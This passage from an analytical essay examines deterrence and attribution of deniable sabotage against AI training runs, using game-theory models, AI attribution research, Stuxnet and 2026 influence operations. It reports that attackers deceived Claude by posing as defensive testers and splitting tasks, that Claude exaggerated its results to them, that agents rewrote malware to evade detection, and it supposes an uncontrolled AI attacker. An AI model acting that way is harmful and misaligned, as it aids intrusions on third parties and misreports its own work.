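A may also want B to believe that it can hit back hard. A can't easily prove this, because demonstrating a secret way into B's computers lets B close it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) extends the model to a defender that can claim any strength without penalty. It keeps a single attacker to focus on the claims.

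Complete honesty is impossible in their model because some defenders would gain by lying if the attacker believed every claim. But partial honesty is possible when the defender is fairly good at recognizing attacks and is not too likely to be strong. A strong defender then always claims to be strong, while a weak one sometimes bluffs and sometimes admits its weakness.

*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt 2019), an earlier version of the paper, has a numerical case in which these claims reduce the chance of an attack from 77.2 to 71.5 percent. Surprisingly, its formulas imply that the attacker strikes about 41 percent of the time after the defender admits weakness and about 87 percent of the time after it claims strength. In this equilibrium, a defender that claims strength always retaliates, with or without evidence, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back. The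 attacker has a reason not to attack a defender that admits weakness, because that defender retaliates only when it has evidence.

In another case, signaling raises the chance of an attack from 26.0 to 72.9 percent and still leaves the defender slightly better off. When attacks are common, the defender seldom retaliates against an innocent party. The extra attacks also happen mostly when the defender is strong and gains more by retaliating.

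These cases use extreme numbers to show what is possible. The defender sees signs of an attack in 45 or 50 percent of the periods when there was none, and wrongful retaliation hurts the attacker nearly as much as deserved retaliation. But the attacker's reason for holding back is plausible outside the model too. If A announced that it would punish B for any major failure in an American-style frontier lab, whatever the cause, B would suffer for accidents anyway and might as well commit the sabotage.

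### Shaping what others suspect

Boasts concern what a victim could do to an attacker, but an attacker can also influence what others infer from the circumstances. Joseph and Malis (2026) point out in *Cover Stories* that a government can hide all direct evidence of a covert act and still be suspected because it got what it wanted. They call this an "unexplained success." The government can reduce suspicion by also doing something public that might have produced the same result.

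Suppose A's largest runs fail by accident 10 percent of the time. Other governments think there is a 30 percent chance that B will sabotage the next one, which would make failure 80 percent likely. If the run fails, they should be about 77 percent sure that B sabotaged it. Now suppose B had also banned exports of a component that A's data centers need, and they think the ban alone gives the run a 40 percent chance of failing. If the ban and the sabotage work independently, they should be only about 49 percent sure of sabotage after a failure.

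The cover story works only if observers are unsure how effective the ban is. If they knew it was useless, they would wonder why B imposed it. A public confrontation also draws attention to B before anything has failed. Joseph and Malis therefore expect governments to use cover stories mainly when direct exposure is unlikely. When exposure is likely, governments rarely dare to act covertly, so observers attribute an unexplained success to luck, but when exposure is unlikely, the absence of proof does not reassure them.

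Their main case is the CIA's 1954 operation to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala. Frank Wisner, who ran the agency's covert operations, warned that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material." While the CIA was arming about 480 rebels, Washington loudly condemned Arbenz, pushed an anticommunist resolution at a regional conference and imposed a blockade after Guatemala bought Czechoslovak weapons. Afterward, American officials pointed to these public steps when asked about covert involvement. A historian who reviewed the affair two years later found little evidence that American officials had joined the plot, but thought the public pressure had mattered.

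The records clearly show that officials worried about suspicion based on circumstantial evidence. Washington's reasons for applying the public pressure are less clear, since it may also have hoped to weaken Arbenz. The best evidence for a deliberate cover story is an American diplomat's account of a talk with a Guatemalan politician in early 1954. The diplomat described the public anticommunist campaign to give the impression that there was no concrete plan to intervene.

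A cover story can keep the victim from understanding a warning. An export ban that confuses other governments could confuse A as well. B can rely on the ban as a warning only if A has another reason to suspect sabotage, such as the ambassador's visit.

### When the attacker wants the victim to know

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, attackers steal plans or break equipment for gain, and they always prefer that the victim notice nothing. The model does not include attacks meant to send a message.

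The model also assumes that the defender never prefers to let a known culprit go unpunished, so it can't represent Truman's decision to keep quiet about Soviet pilots. And the game ends when the defender retaliates, though Baliga and colleagues suggest a version in which every state can both attack and defend. If A wrongly retaliated against C, and C knew who had done it, C might hit back and the conflict would spread. If C couldn't tell who had done it, it might do nothing, which would stop the escalation.

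A message can make A surer of B's guilt than other governments are, because A also knows about B's private deadline. In the earlier example, B attacks half the time and C a fifth of the time, and evidence that looks like B makes other governments 70 percent sure of B's guilt. We assume, as before, that 60 percent of B's sabotage would fall in the week after the deadline, compared with 10 percent of other attacks and accidents. If the run collapses in that week, the same evidence makes A about 93 percent sure.

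The gap between 93 and 70 percent helps B if A hesitates to retaliate when it can't convince other governments. Suppose B gains 0.1 from the damage itself, gains another 1 if A gives up the run, and loses 1 if A retaliates. The chances in this table are invented.

| What B does | Chance A gives up the run | Chance A retaliates | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the sabotage completely | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
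| Sets a private deadline, then denies the sabotage | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Admits the sabotage | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

B does best with the private deadline, but only because A rarely retaliates. If A acts on its own belief, as the defender does in the original model, its 93 percent certainty might make retaliation as likely as after an admission. In that case, B's gain would fall to −0.3, and B would do better to hide the sabotage. The private warning beats hiding only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.4, but some risk must remain for the warning to show resolve.

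An aggressive neighbor gives B cover when B attacks for gain, but makes B's message harder to read when B wants A to know who was responsible. If C began using 80 percent of its opportunities, A's certainty that B was responsible would drop from 93 to 89 percent, even with the deadline. B might then make its next warning more explicit, or decide that warnings don't work and go back to hiding the damage.

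C can do more harm if it finds out about the deadline. Suppose C can imitate B and attack in the same week B would. If A knows this, its confidence that B was responsible falls to 69 percent, and the private warning no longer gives A better evidence than other governments have. If A doesn't know it, A remains 93 percent sure and may punish B for something C did, because it would have little reason to believe B's denial.

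## How AI changes attribution

State A's investigators could use AI to help them decide whether B, C or an accident wrecked the training run. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) uses "attribution" to mean linking evidence to an actor, a campaign or a technique. Some tools might therefore identify only the campaign or technique, while A's cabinet needs to know the actor.

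### Comparing code and behavior

Programmers have habits in how they name things and arrange their code. Code stylometry compares those habits with samples from known authors to identify the most likely author. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models can now do this from a few examples, and that the same instructions worked in a second programming language.

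Investigators often recover only the compiled program, the version that a machine runs, which hides much of its author's style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that attribution is less accurate for compiled programs but still far better than chance. Attackers can also disguise their code. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), altered code fooled an older neural network 42 percent of the time and fooled all but one of the language models less often.

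If B and C both use the same AI model to write their malware, the style of the code reveals little about either government. Some researchers therefore try to identify the AI. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for AI agents to find during attacks. To get a decoy's fake credentials, an agent must first do something revealing, such as write a short record of a change it wants to make. A program then compares the writing with samples from 15 known models.

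A comparison of the agent's writing, combined with whatever the agent declared about itself, identified the right model 90 to 92 percent of the time on two decoys. The researchers tested the writing comparison on tasks or agent software that were not in its training data. In a separate experiment, they identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92 percent of runs. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the declarations became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the model.

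But a decoy works only if the attacker falls for it. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognized open-source decoys 97 percent of the time with a list of clues and 19 percent without one. The right answer was also always among the 15 candidates.

A larger problem for A is that the tool identifies the model, not the government using it. Suppose B's hackers use a certain model in 60 percent of their attacks and C's hackers use it in 40 percent. If A had thought B and C equally likely to be behind the attack, learning that the attacker used this model would raise its suspicion of B from 50 to only 60 percent. A perfect tool would do no better than that, and one that is right 90 percent of the time does almost as well, so more accuracy wouldn't help much.

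Other programs link attacks by the same attacker without identifying who it is. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who slip hidden instructions to several of an organization's AI agents at different times. The program it tested uses the wording of each request and the sequence of tools the agent used to score how likely two sessions are to belong to the same campaign. It scored a pair of sessions from the same campaign higher than an unrelated pair 82 percent of the time. Detectors that judged each session separately did little better than chance. The test included attackers who disguised their work, but none who could see the program's scores and adjust to them.

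A could use such a program to notice that a dozen small faults are related, but it would still have to find out who caused them.

### Agents that read the evidence

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that attributes cyberattacks to hacking groups. The system takes in the attackers' techniques, malware, tools and timing, along with technical traces such as internet addresses. One agent rewrites the analyst's question, another searches a library of threat reports, and a third judges whether the results are relevant. If they aren't, the system searches the web. The last agent names the most likely group and writes a justification.

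Web search is useful in a real investigation but complicates testing on published cases, because the culprit's identity may already be online. A fluent justification is not much of a safeguard, since a language model can write one for a wrong answer.

Early accuracy figures varied widely. In *CyLens* (2025), OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o named the right actor 40 percent of the time, while two much smaller models built for threat intelligence were right 80 and 84 percent of the time. Another OpenAI model, o1, was better at identifying the campaign than the actor, apparently because it could identify a campaign mostly by summarizing the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found models unreliable even on 350 reports about hacking groups known by 2020, which the models should have encountered in training.

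Those models are now old, but *CyberClear*, a test published in September 2026, still found that advanced teams of agents struggled to reconstruct a complete attack from long security logs. The agents did better with extra software that made them gather evidence and check their conclusions. At first, this reconstruction matters more to A than the attacker's name, because the cabinet doesn't yet know that anyone attacked.

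Spotting a false flag is a separate skill from naming the actor, and a system can score well on naming without it. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists the two separately and gives planted text that imitates another group's tools as an example of a false flag. If a false flag has fooled everyone, the published answer is wrong, and a tool that learns from published answers will repeat the mistake.

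### What an AI company can see

A company that runs an AI model for its customers can see an attacker's instructions, which gives it evidence that no victim has. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an investigation based on such evidence. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude and spent ten days working out its extent. The attackers had pretended to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless.

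The records showed about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A single victim would have seen only its own intrusion. The records also showed that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical steps, while people chose the targets and approved important moves at perhaps four to six points per campaign. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyze the data. They banned the accounts, informed the authorities and notified affected organizations.

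Such records need to be checked, because Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. An investigator who believed those messages would have overestimated the damage. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. In its report, it described at length how the operation worked but didn't say what tied it to the Chinese state, so other governments have to take the company's word for it. The day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

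Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives more of the company's reasoning in a case of Russian espionage. One operator spoke Russian, and the attackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic considered this consistent with public reporting that links the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. A third state could imitate the language, but months of interest in Ukrainian drones and diplomats would be harder to fake.

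The same group weakened another kind of evidence. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Investigators who compare code would then have to work with code that keeps changing.

Usage records can also point to the wrong party. In a criminal case from the same report, the attackers stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it against other organizations for about three weeks. Anyone who relied only on the account records would have attributed the attacks to the victim.

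Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, so these records cover many attackers, but only those who use the company's model. B could run a model on its own computers and leave no such records. But if B wanted A to know who was responsible, using an American company's model might be a convenient way to leave a trace.

### Cheaper imitation

AI also helps attackers pretend to be someone else. Investigators often recognize a hacking group by its usual techniques, which MITRE, an American research organization, catalogs publicly. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In 20 experiments, the agents attacked two practice networks that other AI agents were defending.

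In the ten experiments on a business network, the attackers broke into 2 to 12 machines. Depending on the group they were imitating, 55 to 80 percent of their techniques appeared in that group's official profile. Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual with the right AI setup can now pass for a state's hackers, and that false flags become easy.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Groups share many techniques, so an agent with no profile might also have scored fairly well. The agents left out much of what the real groups do, such as using custom malware or covering their tracks. Agents with all five profiles made the same opening moves, and in eight of the ten business experiments the attackers took over the same piece of the defenders' software. And no experienced analysts tried to name the attacker in the experiment.

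The results better support a different worry, that AI will make attackers look alike. Balassone and colleagues describe the imitation as "too generic" rather than too good. All the attacks used the same model and harness, which probably explains some of the similarity. But if many governments come to rely on a few leading models, their attacks could become alike for the same reason. Anthropic has already stopped treating an attacker's sophistication as a reliable clue to its identity, because individuals can now run operations that once took a skilled team.

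*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) describes several ways deterrence could fail, one of them under the heading "Confident attribution becomes impossible." AI might help someone create weapons that are very hard to trace, or produce enough disinformation to hide who used them. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which satellites and forensics would trace to its source. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who wrote the paper and work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, present the scenario as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is.

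Calling the attribution of cyberattacks "impossible" seems too strong. Imitation mainly affects evidence that the attacker controls, such as code and techniques. It has less effect on evidence from a spy in B's government or from the ambassador's private deadline. But A may struggle to show that evidence to anyone else.

### An AI acting without orders

AI also adds a suspect. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI system outside human control could become a new kind of attacker. Deterrence depends on an adversary that understands threats and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and such a system might do neither. They consider this risk serious enough to prepare for, even if it is unlikely to arise soon.

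A suspect that nobody can deter, such as an uncontrolled AI, would make the other suspects harder to deter. In the earlier example with B and C, B was guilty in 120 of the 172 cases that looked like its work, or 70 percent. If an uncontrolled AI produced the same evidence another 28 times, B would be guilty in 120 of 200 cases, or 60 percent. If A's benefit from retaliating is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.75, the chance that A retaliates against B after seeing this evidence falls from about 60 to 47 percent, so B could attack more safely.

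B could also use a runaway AI as an excuse. Unlike a flat denial, which leaves open whether B was involved at all, B would be admitting that its system carried out the sabotage and denying only that anyone told it to. That might calm a crisis, since A could demand that B shut the system down without accusing B's leaders of an attack. But it would also keep the sabotage from working as a warning, because A can't infer B's resolve from something B's leaders didn't choose to do.

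A could ask for the system's logs to test the excuse. Human approvals like the ones Anthropic found would show that people were in charge. If the logs contained none, A would still be unsure, because B's officials could have given an agent a broad goal, such as slowing A's program, and let it choose the target. B might refuse to share the logs even if it were innocent, since they would reveal how its most advanced system works.

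### Which improvements strengthen deterrence

Better evidence doesn't always deter attackers. Baliga and colleagues worked out which improvements help in their model and which can backfire.

| Change in A's evidence | Tool that could cause it | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Agents that trace faults through logs and rule out sabotage | Helps |
| More attacks noticed, with authors as easy to identify as before | Agents that search logs for any kind of attack | Helps |
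| Missed attacks now point to the right state alone | Usage records that lead to the real user | Helps |
| No report instead of a misleading one | Naming agents that decline to guess | Helps |
| More attacks noticed, but with unclear authors | Agents that find subtle damage; identification of a model that several states use | Can backfire |
| Convincing evidence split into certain and less certain | Code comparison that finds a unique signature | Can backfire |

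Reducing false alarms may be the most promising improvement for AI companies, because their training runs often fail by accident. When detection doesn't affect identification, A's suspicion depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, so halving false alarms does as much for A's certainty as doubling detection. In the earlier example, the odd pattern of damage appeared in 50 percent of sabotage cases and 2 percent of accidents, which made sabotage 20 percent likely. If an agent could trace half of those accidents to innocent causes, the same pattern would make sabotage about 34 percent likely.

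Missing an attack can be better than blaming the wrong state. Suppose C attacks, but the evidence makes A suspect B, and A isn't sure enough of C's guilt to punish it. C escapes punishment, as it would have if A had missed the attack. But A also learns from such attacks that evidence against B is unreliable, so it hesitates to punish B when B is guilty. A naming agent that reports "unknown" in such cases avoids that harm.

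Linking attacks to each other, as Park and colleagues do, helps if it connects an anonymous attack to one where A already knows the attacker. A wrong link makes misidentification more likely. Usage records can also either help or mislead A, because an attack made with a stolen key is recorded under the key's owner.

### How a perfect clue can backfire

Baliga and colleagues give the example of a code snippet that only North Korea uses. AI code comparison might find such a signature in B's malware. In this example B is the only suspect, and the alternative is a false alarm.

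Suppose B has 480 opportunities to sabotage A and uses a quarter of them. A sees suspicious evidence after three-quarters of the attacks and after a quarter of the times B does not attack. The evidence therefore appears after 90 real attacks and 90 false alarms, so A is 50 percent sure of B's guilt when it sees it. A's benefit from retaliating is 0.5, which leaves it indifferent between retaliating and not, and it retaliates in two-thirds of the cases where it sees evidence. An attack therefore raises the probability of retaliation from one-sixth to one-half, an increase of one-third. B's gain from each attack is also one-third, so it has no reason to attack more or less often.

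Now A gets a tool that finds the signature in a quarter of all attacks.

1. At B's old rate, 30 of its 120 attacks show the signature, and A always retaliates.
2. Another 60 attacks show only the ordinary evidence, which also appears in the 90 false alarms. A is now only 40 percent sure when the signature is missing, so it stops retaliating in those cases.
3. B's risk of retaliation falls from a third to a quarter, which is less than it gains by attacking, so it attacks more.
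4. When B reaches 160 attacks, ordinary evidence comes from 80 attacks and 80 false alarms. A is 50 percent sure again and retaliates a third of the time, which is enough to stop B from attacking even more.

The tool increased the number of attacks from 120 to 160. A can now punish 40 of them with certainty and gains 0.5 from each punishment, for a total of 20. But A suffers 40 more attacks and loses more than 0.5 from each, since in the model the loss from an attack always exceeds what retaliation can recover. So A is worse off with the better tool.

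This happens only if B knows about the tool. In the model, a secret improvement can't hurt A, but researchers publish their methods, and Pasquini and colleagues have released their code. Once the perfect clue exists, A's ministers may refuse to act without it. A could avoid this by committing in advance to retaliate on the ordinary evidence.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israel's attacks until a better detector catches them all, but the newly caught ones look Saudi. Iran used to be certain that Saudi-looking attacks came from Saudi Arabia. Now it is only about 38 percent sure, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at all of its opportunities instead of half. Many of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an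 Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls from 76 to about 62 percent. Iran stops punishing Israel too, and Israel attacks at all of its opportunities instead of 80 percent.

An AI company could run into the same problem if it installs monitors that detect subtle corruption in a training run but don't show which state was responsible.

### Who else can prove it

Deterrence depends on what A believes, but a deniable warning also depends on what outsiders can prove. If only A learns that B wrecked the run, A understands the warning and can still blame the hardware in public. If outsiders can prove B did it, A's government loses that excuse, and the experiments with the sunken tankers suggest that B's denial then does less to restrain the demand for retaliation.

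AI tools could affect the two kinds of knowledge differently. A can keep its own logs private, but a naming agent that works from published reports could give A an argument it can share without revealing its spies. Outside researchers could use the same agent. A private AI company's records fall somewhere in between. Anthropic informed the authorities during its investigation and went public about two months after noticing the campaign. That left time for quiet diplomacy, but A can't count on every company to wait that long.

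The earlier numerical example shows how this affects the signal. Success was worth 100 to a resolved B and 30 to an unresolved one. Sabotage raised the chance of success by 0.4 but made B lose 5, plus another 50 if others punished B. If others punish B in 80 percent of the cases they can prove, B's expected loss from sabotage is 5 plus 40 times the chance of proof.

| Chance that outsiders can prove it | Expected cost | Net gain, resolved B | Net gain, unresolved B | Who acts |
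|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 31 | 3 | Both |
| 50% | 25 | 15 | −13 | Only the resolved B |
| 95% | 43 | −3 | −31 | Neither |

Better public attribution restores the signal once the chance of proof passes 17.5 percent. Above 87.5 percent the signal disappears again, because even a resolved B no longer sabotages the run. A might be happy with that, but B would lose this way of giving a warning.

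Better private attribution can also destroy the signal. Suppose the chance of proof is 25 percent, which gives sabotage an expected cost of 15. A resolved B gains 25 from sabotage and an unresolved B loses 3, so only a resolved B acts. Then A gets a tool that lets it privately identify who was responsible. A is now more likely to understand the demand, so sabotage raises the chance that A gives in by 0.6 instead of 0.4. An unresolved B now gains 3 from sabotage, so it acts too, and A can no longer tell from the sabotage whether B is resolved.

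The risk of proof makes a warning credible, but that risk is also dangerous. If the chance of proof is 50 percent, half the time A's government has to decide how to respond in front of voters who have seen the evidence.

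## Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and interference with AI data centers

Iranian officials faced a puzzle similar to that of State A's imaginary cabinet when centrifuges kept breaking at the Natanz uranium plant. At least part of the cause was probably Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage them. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for deniable sabotage of a strategic technology program. Iran's rivals feared what it could do once it had enough enriched uranium, much as State B fears what A could do with the results of its training run.

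### What the worm destroyed

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that fuels reactors and, at much higher concentrations, bombs. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service and replaced them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the machines had broken and that Stuxnet could have broken them. About 1,000 is still the usual estimate of the number Stuxnet destroyed, though it rests on those two inferences because there is no count of wrecked machines to rely on. These centrifuges, called IR-1s, often failed without sabotage, but Albright and colleagues hadn't expected so many to fail in a fairly short time.

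In February 2011 the same analysts put the loss at about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). They estimated that routine operation had broken another 1,000, according to Iran Times. So the worm may have roughly doubled Iran's losses while looking like a worse run of the breakdowns its engineers already had.

Stuxnet broke one in nine of the plant's machines, but the loss was more serious than that fraction implies because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. The 9,000 at the plant and the 1,000 that broke in routine operation would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing the machines that Stuxnet broke would have used up a fifth to a half of that reserve.

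An earlier version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It interfered with a third of the centrifuge groups in one section of the plant and kept the operators from noticing. The institute thought this version could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make anyone suspicious.

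### How long Iran blamed itself

The Iranians went on blaming bad parts and their own people for several months after the heavy losses around the start of 2010. If the 2007 version also broke machines, they could have been doing so for almost three years.

Outsiders discovered the sabotage by luck. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. Over the next few months, researchers at the security company Symantec and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, worked out that the worm attacked one particular arrangement of equipment. Albright and colleagues then connected it to the losses at Natanz.

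On November 23 international inspectors reported that enrichment at Natanz had halted. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) called the halt mysterious in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* and asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges (Jerusalem Post report, linked from the paper's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*).

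In 2011 an Iranian general accused the United States and Israel of creating the worm. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in June 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the two countries had built it together in a program that began under President George W. Bush. Neither government has admitted building it.

### How much time did it buy?

Albright and colleagues thought that Stuxnet had set back work at Natanz during 2010 and slowed the plant's expansion. But Stuxnet did not delay the growth of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium. They called the effect "significant" but concluded that destroying centrifuges with a cyberattack may be harder than people think.

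Obama administration officials gave Sanger a much higher estimate, saying that the attacks had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but some experts inside and outside government doubted it. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and inconclusive, and that Iran might even have benefited from the worm by learning to protect its plants.

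Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A plant can lose a ninth of its centrifuges and still produce more enriched uranium if the others run better. The officials' estimate also depends on how many centrifuges Iran would have installed without the worm, which nobody can observe. People who ran an expensive secret program also have a reason to overstate its results. The stockpile is better evidence because inspectors measured it. A delay of some months to the plant's expansion seems more likely than a two-year delay to the whole program.

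Sabotaging a training run could be more or less effective than Stuxnet. Stuxnet could not destroy the uranium Iran had already enriched, whereas an attack that ruins a half-trained model and its saved copies destroys weeks of work. But A would keep its chips, data and everything its engineers had learned, and could start again as soon as it trusted its machines.

### Was it a warning?

According to Sanger, the attackers wanted the Iranians to blame their own incompetence, so at first they can't have meant the damage as a warning.

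The sabotage might have become a warning once the worm was public. Iran would have known what the attackers wanted, because the UN Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. Albright and colleagues wrote that the attack "rattled the Iranians". But Iran could be frightened by the attackers' skill and still learn little about their resolve.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo's theory gives some reason to see the sabotage as a sign of resolve. The operation took years and considerable expertise, and it risked retaliation by physically damaging another country's equipment in peacetime. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) suggests the opposite. Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, meaning that fear of the consequences keeps a state from using more force. On that view, Tehran could have taken the worm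 as a sign that its enemies didn't want to bomb Iran.

Lindsay's view fits this case better. The attackers hid the worm so well that they must have thought the risk of punishment was low, and even a government with little resolve will act when the risk is low. Iran could learn that some country was willing to sabotage Natanz in secret, but not what that country would do when sabotage stopped working.

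Sanger reported that Washington also hoped the program would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Israel was a partner in the operation, so it knew who was responsible and how much effort the United States was making. As with Mobutu in Angola, a friend could interpret the covert act more easily than an adversary could.

### What Iran did afterward

Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. It also seems to have retaliated. Starting in late 2011, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and in 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the attacks. In August 2012, malware erased data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. American officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

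A leaked 2013 National Security Agency memo described the attacks on the banks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. If the agency was right, Iran answered deniable sabotage with deniable disruption of a different, less sensitive kind of target. But the West was also tightening sanctions on Iran's banks at the time, so an American official could reasonably have thought the hackers were protesting the sanctions.

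Iran reacted differently in April 2021, when a sudden loss of power damaged centrifuges at Natanz. According to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, the plant was first reported unharmed, but officials later acknowledged the damage. This time Iran blamed Israel by name almost immediately. Within a week it answered the sabotage openly by starting to enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and close to what weapons need. This response is especially bad for arms race stability, because Iran understood that someone wanted it to stop and sped up instead.

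Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, but only after years of sanctions and direct talks, so it is hard to attribute much of that to the worm. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz openly. Sabotage had only postponed the choice between tolerating the plant and attacking it.

### Posing as angry Americans

In the AI competition, the deniable interference on record for 2026 is much milder. It consists of posts on social media.

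In June OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it thought likely originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and comic strips about data centers raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted them on X with links to real news stories about power prices. The second group mostly attacked American tariffs. OpenAI connected it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

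OpenAI said the people behind the first campaign probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They had used ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how to keep platforms from detecting their accounts. Victims rarely see internal documents like these. But OpenAI showed only a link to provincial governments, not that the national leadership in Beijing ordered the campaign. It could not establish which institution was involved with the second group.

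OpenAI found no evidence that the data center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and it put the tariffs campaign in the lowest category of a scale for the reach of such operations. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*. The reply rejected the accusation but did not address the details.

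In August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them were posting about data centers and energy policy in ways that X thought could manipulate the debate. Their themes were much the same as in OpenAI's case. X suspended the accounts that broke its rules but gave no details about who ran them, what tied them to China or how many people they reached (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). Without that evidence, outsiders can't judge the attribution for themselves.

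Both companies would also benefit if foreigners were behind the opposition to data centers, because that would make it easier to dismiss. OpenAI needs data centers, and X's owner, Elon Musk, builds them.

Most of the opposition is clearly American, and two hundred accounts with unknown reach can't explain how widespread it is. In November, voters backed 40 of 41 local ballot measures restricting AI data centers, according to *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026). *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports a June poll in which more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on building them.

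Politicians took the foreign link more seriously. Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate whether the Chinese Communist Party was manipulating public opinion. The request is reasonable if it leads to evidence about particular accounts. But it risks a false alarm, because China would benefit from slower construction in the United States, and people may treat that benefit as proof that China caused the slowdown. Joseph and Malis's "unexplained success" involves the same inference, except that here ordinary Americans had already supplied an explanation.

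*China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the campaign as a deceptive attempt to stop a rival from building, not as a message to Washington. OpenAI compares it to a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over a plant it planned in Texas to process rare earths, minerals whose supply China dominates. In both cases the operators needed readers to believe they were Americans, so the US government could not learn anything about China's resolve from the posts. The campaigns also cost so little that even a government with little at stake could have run them.

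### Drones over Yandex

The attacks that physically damaged data centers in 2026 took place in wars. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers on September 23, and by early October it had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry openly acknowledged the strikes, which it officially called a "forced digital detox", and said the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian military, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

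On October 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Nobody was hurt, but the site stopped working completely. It houses two of the company's three supercomputers for training neural networks. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Yandex uses them to train its language model, YandexGPT.

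The data center occupies part of the site of a machine-tool plant that also serves the defense industry, and for a few hours it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit. The Ukrainian government made no official statement at first. Then President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was certainly capable of striking Russian data centers and that "we always respond in kind" (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). Kanchwala noted that Zelensky had not claimed the strike, but few people could have missed the implication that Ukraine had meant to hit the data center.

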